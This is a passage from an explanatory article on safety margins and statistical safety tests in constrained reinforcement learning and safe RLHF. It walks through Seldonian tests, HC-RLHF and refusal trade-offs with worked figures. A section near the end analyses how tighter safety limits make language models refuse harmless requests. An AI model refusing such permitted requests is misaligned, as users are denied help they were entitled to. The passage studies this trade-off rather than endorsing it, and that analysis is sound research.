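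The developer has to estimate that rate from the safe policy's data. If 1,000 calibration cases include ten shortcuts, five of them unsafe, each shortcut now counts about 11 times. The method also adds one imaginary unsafe case with the largest weight, which contributes 1.1 percentage points and brings the estimate to 6.6%. It would contribute 0.1 points if the policy had not changed, so this margin grows as the new policy moves away from the safe one. The method raises β from a small value and stops before the estimate exceeds the permitted rate.

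In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the test's rules. The method let the developer hold the violation rate near a chosen level. The best results came with permitted rates above 60%, so the experiment provides little evidence about control at the low rates a safety requirement would allow.

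The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets and situations, as Prinster and colleagues acknowledge, and it includes a small additional term for the instability of β. It also assumes a stable mix of situations and exact weights, though in practice they approximate the weights. For a language model, a change in users' prompts would break the assumption of a stable mix even if the model stayed the same.

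## Can a safety test at the end replace the margin?

A final test can replace the margin as a way to keep unsafe models out of use, but it will probably reject most models trained without a margin. In the running example, half of the runs trained exactly to the limit of 25 end up over it. If each model must pass a test on 400 new episodes, only about 1% of the released models are over the limit, but the test rejects 70% of the runs. Training with a margin makes a model likely to pass, so a developer will usually want both a margin and a test.

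### Train first, then test on new data

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general design for learning algorithms with a built-in test. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A simple one works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train one model, the candidate.
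3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The bound is

average cost + t × s / √n

where n is the number of test episodes, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution. Suppose the developer wants a noncompliant candidate to have at most a 5% chance of passing. With 400 episodes and a standard deviation of 20, t is 1.65 and s/√n is 1. A candidate that averages 23 in the test has a bound of 24.65 and passes. One that averages 24 has a bound of 25.65 and fails, although its measured average is under the limit.

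The test's guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trained the candidate, as long as training never used the test data. A biased critic or a slow multiplier may produce a bad candidate, but neither makes the test more likely to pass a bad candidate.

Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm that adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. It could replace the initial treatment only if the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, it never made low blood sugar more common, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized it.

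The Seldonian algorithm kept the initial treatment when it had too little data. The design needs such a fallback, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the design may not be viable when the algorithm must return a model. A language-model developer could go back to the model from before safety training, but that model may be less safe than the rejected candidate, so the safe fallback may be to release nothing.

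The t-test also assumes that the measured average is roughly normally distributed, an assumption that can fail badly when disasters are rare. Suppose a robot's episodes have a cost of 23, except for one in 400, which has a cost of 1,000. The true average cost is 25.4, which is over the limit. But there is a 37% chance that 400 test episodes include no disaster, and then the bound is 23 and the robot passes.

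Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption and requires only that costs have a known range. But for costs between 0 and 1,000, it adds 61 to the average of 400 episodes, so no robot could pass. It would take about 550,000 episodes to reduce that addition to 1.65, the amount the t-test adds. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept approximate tests in practice, but call the resulting algorithms "quasi-Seldonian".

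### Why a candidate at the limit usually fails

The test has to reject nearly all candidates just over the limit, and it can barely distinguish them from candidates at the limit, so a candidate with a true average of exactly 25 passes only 5% of the time. The table shows the chance of passing for other true averages, again with a standard deviation of 20 between episodes.

| True average cost | Chance of passing with 400 test episodes | Chance of passing with 1,600 test episodes |
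|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% |
| 24 | 26% | 64% |
| 23 | 64% | 99% |
| 22 | 91% | over 99.9% |

More test episodes help candidates that are below the limit, but not one that is exactly at it.

The developer can build the test's allowance into training by requiring the candidate's average plus 1.65 to be at most 25. A candidate with a true average of 23.35 would then pass half the time. The UMass Amherst tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that the odds are often worse when reward and safety conflict. Training fits the candidate to the first part of the data, so it looks safer on that data than it is.

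The tutorial's remedy, which it calls "a hack", is to double the allowance during training and leave it unchanged in the test. In the example, the training limit becomes 21.7, a margin of 3.3, and a candidate whose true average is 21.7 has a 95% chance of passing. More generally, with the doubled allowance, a candidate at the training limit is about as likely to pass the test as a candidate at the required limit is to fail it.

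The calculation holds only if the developer knows the candidate's true average. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for training and kept 80% for the test. With that split, a developer who has 400 test episodes has 100 for training, and an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 2. A candidate that averages 21.7 on those 100 episodes passes the test about 77% of the time, before allowing for overfitting.

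### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this design to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a margin to Safe RLHF's limit on average harm and then tests the finished model on new prompts. The training constraint is

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

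where τ is the required limit. K depends on the number of answers in each training batch, B, and the number in the safety test, n:

K = 4 × t(B) / √B + 2 × t(n) / √n

Here t(B) is the 90th percentile of a t distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, because the permitted failure rate is 10%. The first term allows for the noise in each batch and for training's tendency to favor underestimated costs. The second term is the doubled allowance for the test. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because those values balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments.

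The training run used four graphics processors with 32 answers on each, and the safety test used 4,000 examples. If B is the 32 answers on one processor, K is 0.93 + 0.04 = 0.97. If B is all 128 answers, K is 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50. For costs with a standard deviation of 5, the margin is therefore 4.8 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

With 4,000 answers, the test's allowance is only 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.1 in this example. The training margin is roughly 25 to 50 times as large, so any candidate that meets the training constraint is almost certain to pass the test.

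The margin also changes which answers are worth improving during training. In the earlier example, a model's two answers have harm scores of −10 and +5. Their average is −2.5 and their standard deviation is 7.5, so with K at 0.97 the left side of the constraint is 4.8, well over a limit of 0. Lowering the safe answer's score to −11 reduces it by less than 0.02, because the larger spread nearly cancels the lower average. Lowering the unsafe answer's score to +4 reduces it by almost 1. Training with this constraint therefore gives much less reward for offsetting unsafe answers with very safe ones. However, the final test limits only the average, so the guarantee doesn't rule out such offsetting.

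### What the experiments show

In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with a limit of 0 and a permitted failure rate of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. Having no failures in 30 trials rules out a failure rate above about 10% at 95% confidence. But each trial drew its 1,000 training examples from the same dataset, so the trials varied less than they would have with 30 new datasets.

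These results are good evidence that the margin works, but almost no evidence that the test does, because there were no noncompliant candidates for it to reject. Training candidates close to the limit and counting how many noncompliant ones pass would check the test better.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at five limits. The table shows whether each model met the limit on a large separate dataset.

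| Limit on average cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Exceeded | Met |
| −12 | Exceeded | Met |

The margin probably explains the difference at −9 and −12, since a test can reject a model but can't make it safer. Safe RLHF might have met both limits if it had trained to stricter ones. But each result comes from a single trial, so some of the difference could be luck. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial per limit can't establish a failure rate.

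A learned cost model supplied the harm scores for training, the safety test and the final check. If it scores a harmful answer as safe, that error affects all three, and more test prompts won't reveal it. GPT-4o-mini compared the two Llama models' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time.

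All the models were small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that this may stop being true as people rephrase requests to evade safeguards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey, still lists how to certify safe deployment under uncertainty as an open research question.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole distribution of harm scores instead of their average. For any harm score, the share of answers above it should be no larger for the trained model than for a reference model. Safe answers then can't compensate for unsafe ones, but the requirement is looser if the reference model is less safe.

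### Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose candidate fails can train another with a new seed and test again. Each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose ten independent candidates are all just over the limit, and each has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If the developer never gives up, an unsafe model will eventually pass, although every individual test works as designed.

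The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure rate equally among the attempts, as in the earlier example with ten settings. With ten attempts, each candidate gets a 1% chance of passing wrongly, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%. In the robot example, this lowers the highest measured average that passes from 23.7 to 22.7. The developer could instead keep it at 23.7 by running about 3.3 times as many test episodes.

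The attempts don't need to have equal shares. A developer who trains with a margin and expects the first candidate to pass could give that candidate 5.5% and each of the other nine 0.5%. The total is still 10%, and the first test is only slightly stricter than it would be if it were the only one.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, examine a related problem. A company that updates a medical device's software may have to test each new version on the same patients' data because collecting more is expensive. They point out that the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the versions are similar, because they then tend to pass or fail together. In the example with ten candidates, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in any two test results lowers the chance of a wrong pass from 65% to about 40%.

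Reusing test data creates another problem, because the developer learns from each result. If the first test shows which prompts caused trouble, the developer can fix the model's responses to those prompts without making it safer on others. Feng and colleagues limit this by revealing only whether each version passed, but what the developer tries next may still depend on every earlier result. Ten tests allow 1,023 possible combinations of version and earlier results. A simple correction has to cover them all, so each test could have a failure rate of only 0.01%. A developer who stops at the first pass needs to correct for just ten, because each new attempt happens only if all the earlier ones failed.

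Fresh test data prevent the developer from fitting a model to the test, but the developer still has to correct for repeated attempts. The 65% figure applies even if each of the ten candidates gets its own new episodes.

A developer can avoid the correction by testing only one candidate. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) recommend using part of the data to choose the candidate and the rest for a single test. To choose among seeds, the developer could train ten runs, compare them on one set of episodes, and test only the best on a separate set. If that run is unsafe, its chance of passing is still at most 5%, even if it won the comparison by luck.

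Suppose the ten runs center on 25, with a standard deviation of 3, and the developer compares them on 100 episodes each. The run with the lowest measured average has a true average of about 21.2. It passes a test on 400 new episodes about 80% of the time, slightly less often than a single run trained to 20 would.

*CSPI-MT* (2024) finds that when measurements are noisy, a single chosen candidate often fails the safety test, and the existing policy stays in place. The paper therefore tests several candidates, with bounds that hold for all of them at once.

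In practice, the bias from reusing data may be small. Thomas and colleagues describe one method that discards its test data after each accepted policy and another that keeps them. They prefer the second, although its guarantee is weaker, because its test set keeps growing. In their experiments with this method, the share of policies wrongly declared safe was zero in two tasks and below 0.6% in the third, compared with a permitted 5%. However, a developer under pressure to release a model might try to exploit the test, which their algorithm was not designed to do.

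Adding episodes after a narrow failure also counts as a second attempt. A candidate at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test with 400 episodes. If the developer adds 400 more after a failure and tests again, the candidate's overall chance of passing rises to 8%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes sequential tests that account for repeated testing and remain valid whenever the developer stops.

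### Extra runs or a larger margin

The table compares training limits for a developer who retrains until a model passes. It assumes that runs center on the training limit with a standard deviation of 3, and that the developer tests each run once on 400 new episodes, using a test with a 5% error rate.

| Training limit | Runs over 25 | Runs that pass | Average runs per release | Released models over 25 |
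|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 30% | 3.3 | 0.9% |
| 22 | 16% | 67% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 86% | 1.2 | 0.06% |
| 18 | 1% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.01% |

Repeated testing does little harm here, even without a correction, because many runs comply and those runs are far more likely to pass than the others. In the earlier example, none of the ten candidates complied, so any model that passed was unsafe. A developer who doesn't know which case applies needs the correction.

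The first few units of margin save the most training. Lowering the training limit from 25 to 22 saves almost two runs per release, while lowering it from 20 to 18 saves about a tenth of a run. If a run takes minutes, as in some simulated tasks, a developer might prefer a small margin and a few extra runs. If a run takes weeks, the developer may have only one model to test, and a margin of 5 still leaves a 14% chance that the test rejects it.

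Running more test episodes may be a more efficient way to reduce that chance. Increasing the number of episodes from 400 to 10,000 would raise the pass rate from 86% to 94% for runs trained to 20. For runs trained to 25, it would rise only from 30% to 46%, because half of them really are over the limit.

A test also protects a developer who has misjudged the margin. Suppose a biased cost estimate makes runs center on 30 when the developer expected 25. Without a test, 95% of released models would be over the limit. The 400-episode test would reduce that to about 5%, but the developer would need an average of 56 runs to get one that passes. The developer could tell from so many failures that something was wrong with the training.

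Farzaneh and Simeone point out that even one full training run is a major expense for the largest models, so they focus on settings a developer can change after training, such as the temperature or the strictness of a safety filter. A developer whose model fails could test stricter filter settings without retraining, though each new setting counts as another attempt.

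## What does a tighter limit cost in performance?

Tightening the limit by a small margin reduces reward by about the margin times the Lagrange multiplier, λ. If λ settles at 2 with a limit of 25, training to 24 should lose about 2 units of reward. Each further unit of margin reduces reward by at least as much as the one before, until no policy can meet the limit. In experiments, the same change of limit did not reduce reward in one task but removed most of it in others.

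### The multiplier as a price

Write V(d) for the highest average reward that any policy can earn with an average cost of at most d, and λ for the optimal multiplier at that limit. Lagrangian methods rest on the fact that no policy can score above V(d) when each unit of cost over the limit counts as a loss of λ:

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d) ≤ V(d)

If a policy leaves a margin of m, then C(π) − d is −m or lower, and the inequality becomes

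R(π) ≤ V(d) − λ × m

A margin of m therefore lowers performance by at least λ × m. By the same argument at the training limit, d − m, the loss is at most λ′ × m, where λ′ is the optimal multiplier at that limit. With λ = 2 at a limit of 25 and λ′ = 3 at a limit of 20, a margin of 5 lowers performance by between 10 and 15. For a small margin the two multipliers are nearly equal, so the loss is close to λ × m.

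A developer who has trained only to the tighter limit can use the upper bound. If λ settled at 3 with a limit of 20, training to a limit of 25 could have increased reward by at most 15. This assumes that training found a nearly optimal policy and that λ had stopped changing.

### A bound from one safer policy

Before training, a developer doesn't know λ but may know of a policy that is safer than required. Suppose the best policy at a limit of 25 earns 100, and a cautious policy has a cost of 5 and earns 40. A robot that uses the best policy in three episodes out of four and the cautious one in the fourth has an average cost of 20 and an average reward of 85. The best policy at a limit of 20 must earn at least that much, so a margin of 5 costs at most 15. In general,

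lost reward ≤ m × (best reward − cautious reward) / (d − cautious cost)

The denominator is the slack, the distance between the limit and the cost of the cautious policy. Here the fraction is 60/20, or 3 units of reward per unit of margin. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal multiplier can't exceed this fraction.

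A developer who doesn't know either policy's reward can still bound the loss using the range of possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 100, the two policies' rewards differ by at most 100, so a margin of 5 lowers the reward by at most 25. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* proves a bound of this kind for margins of up to half the slack.

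The bound is much worse when no policy has a cost far below the limit. If the cautious policy has a cost of 22 instead of 5, the slack is only 3 and each unit of margin may reduce reward by 20, so a margin of 2 could reduce it by 40. With a margin of 3, the robot may have to use the cautious policy all the time.

If the lowest cost any policy can achieve is 22, no policy can meet a training limit of 20, and the multiplier λ never settles. With a step size of 0.035 and a cost that stays at 22, λ rises by 0.07 at every update, and eventually reward has almost no influence on training. A developer can check for this problem in advance by training one policy only to minimize cost. That policy's average cost is roughly the tightest achievable limit, and its reward is the figure needed for the bound.

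### Margins that cancel optimization error

Theorists use this bound to show that a margin can remove violations with little loss of reward. Suppose that after a certain number of updates, training guarantees an average cost at most 0.5 over its limit and an average reward at most 0.5 below the best possible under that limit. If the deployment limit is 25 and the developer trains to 24.5, the average cost is at most 25. At 3 units of reward per unit of margin, the margin lowers the best possible reward by at most 1.5, so the total shortfall is at most 2. More training reduces the error, which allows a smaller margin and so a smaller shortfall.

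In the analysis by Ying and colleagues, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of updates, so halving the margin takes eight times as many updates.

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study a system that learns while in use. Their safety margin starts large, because the system knows little at first, and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k at episode k. They prove that this keeps the total violation below a fixed bound, however many episodes follow. The lost reward grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

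The margins in the proof are far too large to use directly. In a tiny problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, suppose the limit is 5 and a policy with a cost of 1 exists. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin above 4 for roughly the first 2.4 billion episodes. During that time the tightened limit is below 1, and there may be no policy that meets it.

"Zero violation" also has different meanings in these theorems. For Ying and colleagues, it applies to the average over all the policies that training produces. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that using this guarantee means storing every policy and picking one at random, and that any single policy may be far over the limit. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which policies under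 the limit offset those over it, from hard violation, which counts only the excesses. A guarantee on the average limits only soft violation, and hard violation can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes while soft violation stays at zero.

The guarantee in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation* holds on average over the randomness of training, not necessarily in every run. In the paper's 200 simulations of a queue with room for five customers, the average with a margin met both constraints, and the reward was similar to the reward without one.

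Liu and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for a system that starts with a known safe policy. With high probability, every policy the system uses complies with the limit. It uses the known policy until its estimates are good enough, and then considers only policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

Lu and colleagues prove that their method's final policy exceeds the limit by at most a chosen error and falls short of the best reward by at most the same error. Tightening the training limit by that error would therefore make the final policy meet the original limit. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates.

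A developer can't calculate the margin for a deep network from any of these results. Liu and colleagues and *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation* assume a finite list of states and actions. Lu and colleagues allow larger problems, but only with policies built from fixed features. Ying and colleagues' theory can include neural networks, but it assumes that the network can represent every possible policy. They also leave the amount of data needed to future work. The theorems mainly describe how fast the error shrinks, and its size depends on constants that nobody knows for a real network.

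The theory also suggests that a long enough run needs almost no margin. But in one task, Spoor and colleagues found a spread of 8.39 between seeds after training each model for 35 million steps. A margin based only on optimization error doesn't cover that spread.

### The price in eight robot tasks

To measure how much reward is lost under a tighter limit, Spoor and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They plotted average reward against average cost for eight tasks. The resulting curve estimates the frontier, the highest reward achievable at each cost, and its slope is the reward lost per unit of margin.

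The slopes differed between tasks and within some of them. When a robot had to circle inside a boundary, the curve was steep at costs below about 20 and nearly flat above that. When it had to press buttons, the slope was roughly the same everywhere. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The last of these shapes can't be the true frontier, because a robot could earn more than the curve shows by alternating between policies from the two ends of the flat stretch and policies beyond it. Training probably missed better policies in that range, or the smoothing distorted a noisy curve.

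Spoor and colleagues also trained each task with an ordinary, self-adjusting multiplier at two limits. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Task | Limits compared | Cost achieved | Reward | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 and 10 | 19.9 and 9.6 | 41.8 and 42.4 | +2% |
| Goal | 25 and 10 | 25.5 and 9.1 | 22.8 and 6.6 | −71% |
| Button | 25 and 10 | 26.7 and 7.8 | 5.6 and 0.5 | −92% |
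| Push | 25 and 10 | 25.4 and 8.9 | 4.4 and 0.6 | −87% |
| Hopper | 400 and 25 | 358 and 25 | 1,683 and 1,683 | 0% |
| Walker2d | 400 and 25 | 382 and 23 | 3,400 and 3,128 | −8% |
| HalfCheetah | 400 and 25 | 315 and 22 | 2,940 and 2,746 | −7% |
| Ant | 400 and 25 | 323 and 28 | 2,727 and 3,387 | +24% |

Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 removed most of the reward in three navigation tasks and none in the fourth, Circle. The Circle result doesn't fit well with the steep section of that task's smoothed curve of reward against cost. Reward did not drop at a cost of 9.6, and training with a fixed multiplier earned a reward of 43.4 at a cost of 3.9, so the steep section probably lies at lower costs than the curve suggests.

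A margin of 15 is larger than most developers would need, but the same data can be used to estimate the effect of a smaller one. Mixing the policies trained at the two limits would lower the average cost on Goal by 5 and the reward by 4.9, or 22%. On Button and Push, the reward would fall by about a quarter. Training directly to the smaller margin should do at least as well as mixing, if training works properly.

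The table probably understates how much reward is lost to a tighter limit in the last four tasks. A looser limit can't lower the highest achievable reward, so the Ant result means that training at a limit of 400 didn't reach the highest reward possible. On Walker2d, training with a fixed multiplier reached a reward of 4,334 at a cost of about 410, well above the 3,400 reached with the ordinary multiplier at a limit of 400.

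A tighter limit can also reduce reward only slightly because training doesn't enforce it. With PID control on Goal, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the reward by 10%, but the average cost fell only from 30.8 to 27.5. Developers should therefore compare rewards at the costs models actually achieve.

The theoretical loss in performance applies to the best policy at each limit, and trained models often perform well below that policy. A better training method can therefore improve both safety and performance, as RePO did for Alpaca-7B. A safer method can also perform worse. In the 30-seed experiment, Canary complied in every EcoAnt run but earned less than half as much reward as CPO. In the chemical reactor, backoffs reduced the product by 22%.

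### Unnecessary refusals

The loss in reward from a tighter limit can also rise steeply for language models. In the earlier selection experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, λ rose from 0.61 to 1.66 and then to 17.37 as the limit tightened from −4.00 to −4.25 and then to −4.50. By the inequalities above, the first step lowers reward by between 0.15 and 0.42 units. The second step is the same size and may lower it by up to 4.3 units.

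A language model trained to a tighter safety limit can refuse more harmless requests. For instance, it may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because the question shares words with a dangerous one. Such refusals may barely lower an average helpfulness score if few of the test prompts resemble harmful ones, so a developer should measure them separately on harmless prompts that do.

A simple calculation shows how quickly unnecessary refusals can increase as the limit tightens. Suppose a model in effect gives each request a risk score and refuses those above a threshold. Scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 3 apart. The table shows the share of harmless requests refused at several permitted rates, both for this model and for one that separates the two groups better.

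| Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused, averages 3 apart | Harmless requests refused, averages 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 25% | 4.7% |
| 0.5% | 34% | 7.7% |

If the required rate is 2% and the developer trains to 1%, the first model refuses 25% of harmless requests instead of 17%. When only one request in 100 is harmful, the margin causes about 770 more unnecessary refusals for each harmful request that it stops the model from answering. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how much damage answering that harmful request would do.

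The better model refuses fewer harmless requests at the 0.5% rate than the first one does at 2%. Improving a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may therefore preserve more helpfulness than any choice of margin. Real scores are unlikely to follow such simple distributions, so a developer would need to measure both error rates at several training limits.

### Choosing the limit after training

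Some methods let a developer change the limit without retraining, which helps because the developer often doesn't know how large a margin a model needs until training is finished. If a model given a limit of 25 averages 27, the developer can lower the limit and test the model again.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a single policy that takes the limit as an input. A self-driving car could use a looser limit on an empty highway than in a crowded city. The method collects experience at a few limits and learns to predict rewards and costs at the limits in between. Yao and colleagues prove that the prediction error shrinks with more training limits, if the predictions change smoothly with the limit.

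A policy that is given a target cost may not deliver that cost. The constrained decision transformer (CDT), which learns from recorded episodes, takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, and developers typically set the target cost to the limit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a statistical model to choose both targets. For an Ant robot running in a circle, this lowered the average cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. With the Hopper robot, CDT's cost was only 12% of the limit. Better targets raised the cost to 42% of the limit and the reward from 0.68 to 0.83 by removing part of an unnecessarily large margin.

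A developer can also decide in advance how much reward to give up. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests eight weights on cost, from 0.3 to 1,000, and caps the weight at a level where the model still earns more than 75% of the reward it earns with no weight on cost. For a version with a fixed weight, it then looks for the weight with the lowest violation rate among those that cause no clear loss of reward. In one navigation task, even the smallest weight, 0.3, reduced the reward by more than a quarter.

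Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) combines two policies during an episode. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost, using only recorded data. At each step, both policies propose an action, and CAPS chooses between them:

1. For each action, it adds the cost so far to the predicted future cost if the robot takes that action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.
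2. It discards any action whose total is over the limit.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose the cost so far is 12 and the reward-maximizing policy proposes an action with a predicted future cost of 10. The total is 22, so CAPS allows the action with a limit of 25 but not with a limit of 20.

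The better of two versions of CAPS met the limit in 34 of 38 tasks, compared with 19 for CDT. These figures are averages over three limits and three seeds. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CAPS had an average cost of 0.72 times the limit and a reward of 0.36, while CDT had a cost of 1.66 times the limit and a reward of 0.54.

CAPS was less reliable at tight limits. It complied in 33 tasks when the limit was 20 or 40, depending on the task, but in only 18 when the limit was 5 or 10. This is probably because an error of a few units in the predicted cost matters more when the limit is small. Chemingui and colleagues also note that the tasks' designers intended them for looser limits.

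Even with perfect predictions, CAPS may need a margin, because some possible outcomes of an action may leave the robot with a higher unavoidable cost than others. Chemingui and colleagues prove that if this cost differs by at most ε between the outcomes of any one action, the average cost over an episode of T steps exceeds the limit by at most T × ε, as long as the limit is achievable. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.01, the excess could be as much as 10. To guarantee an average of at most 25, the developer would have to set the limit to 15.
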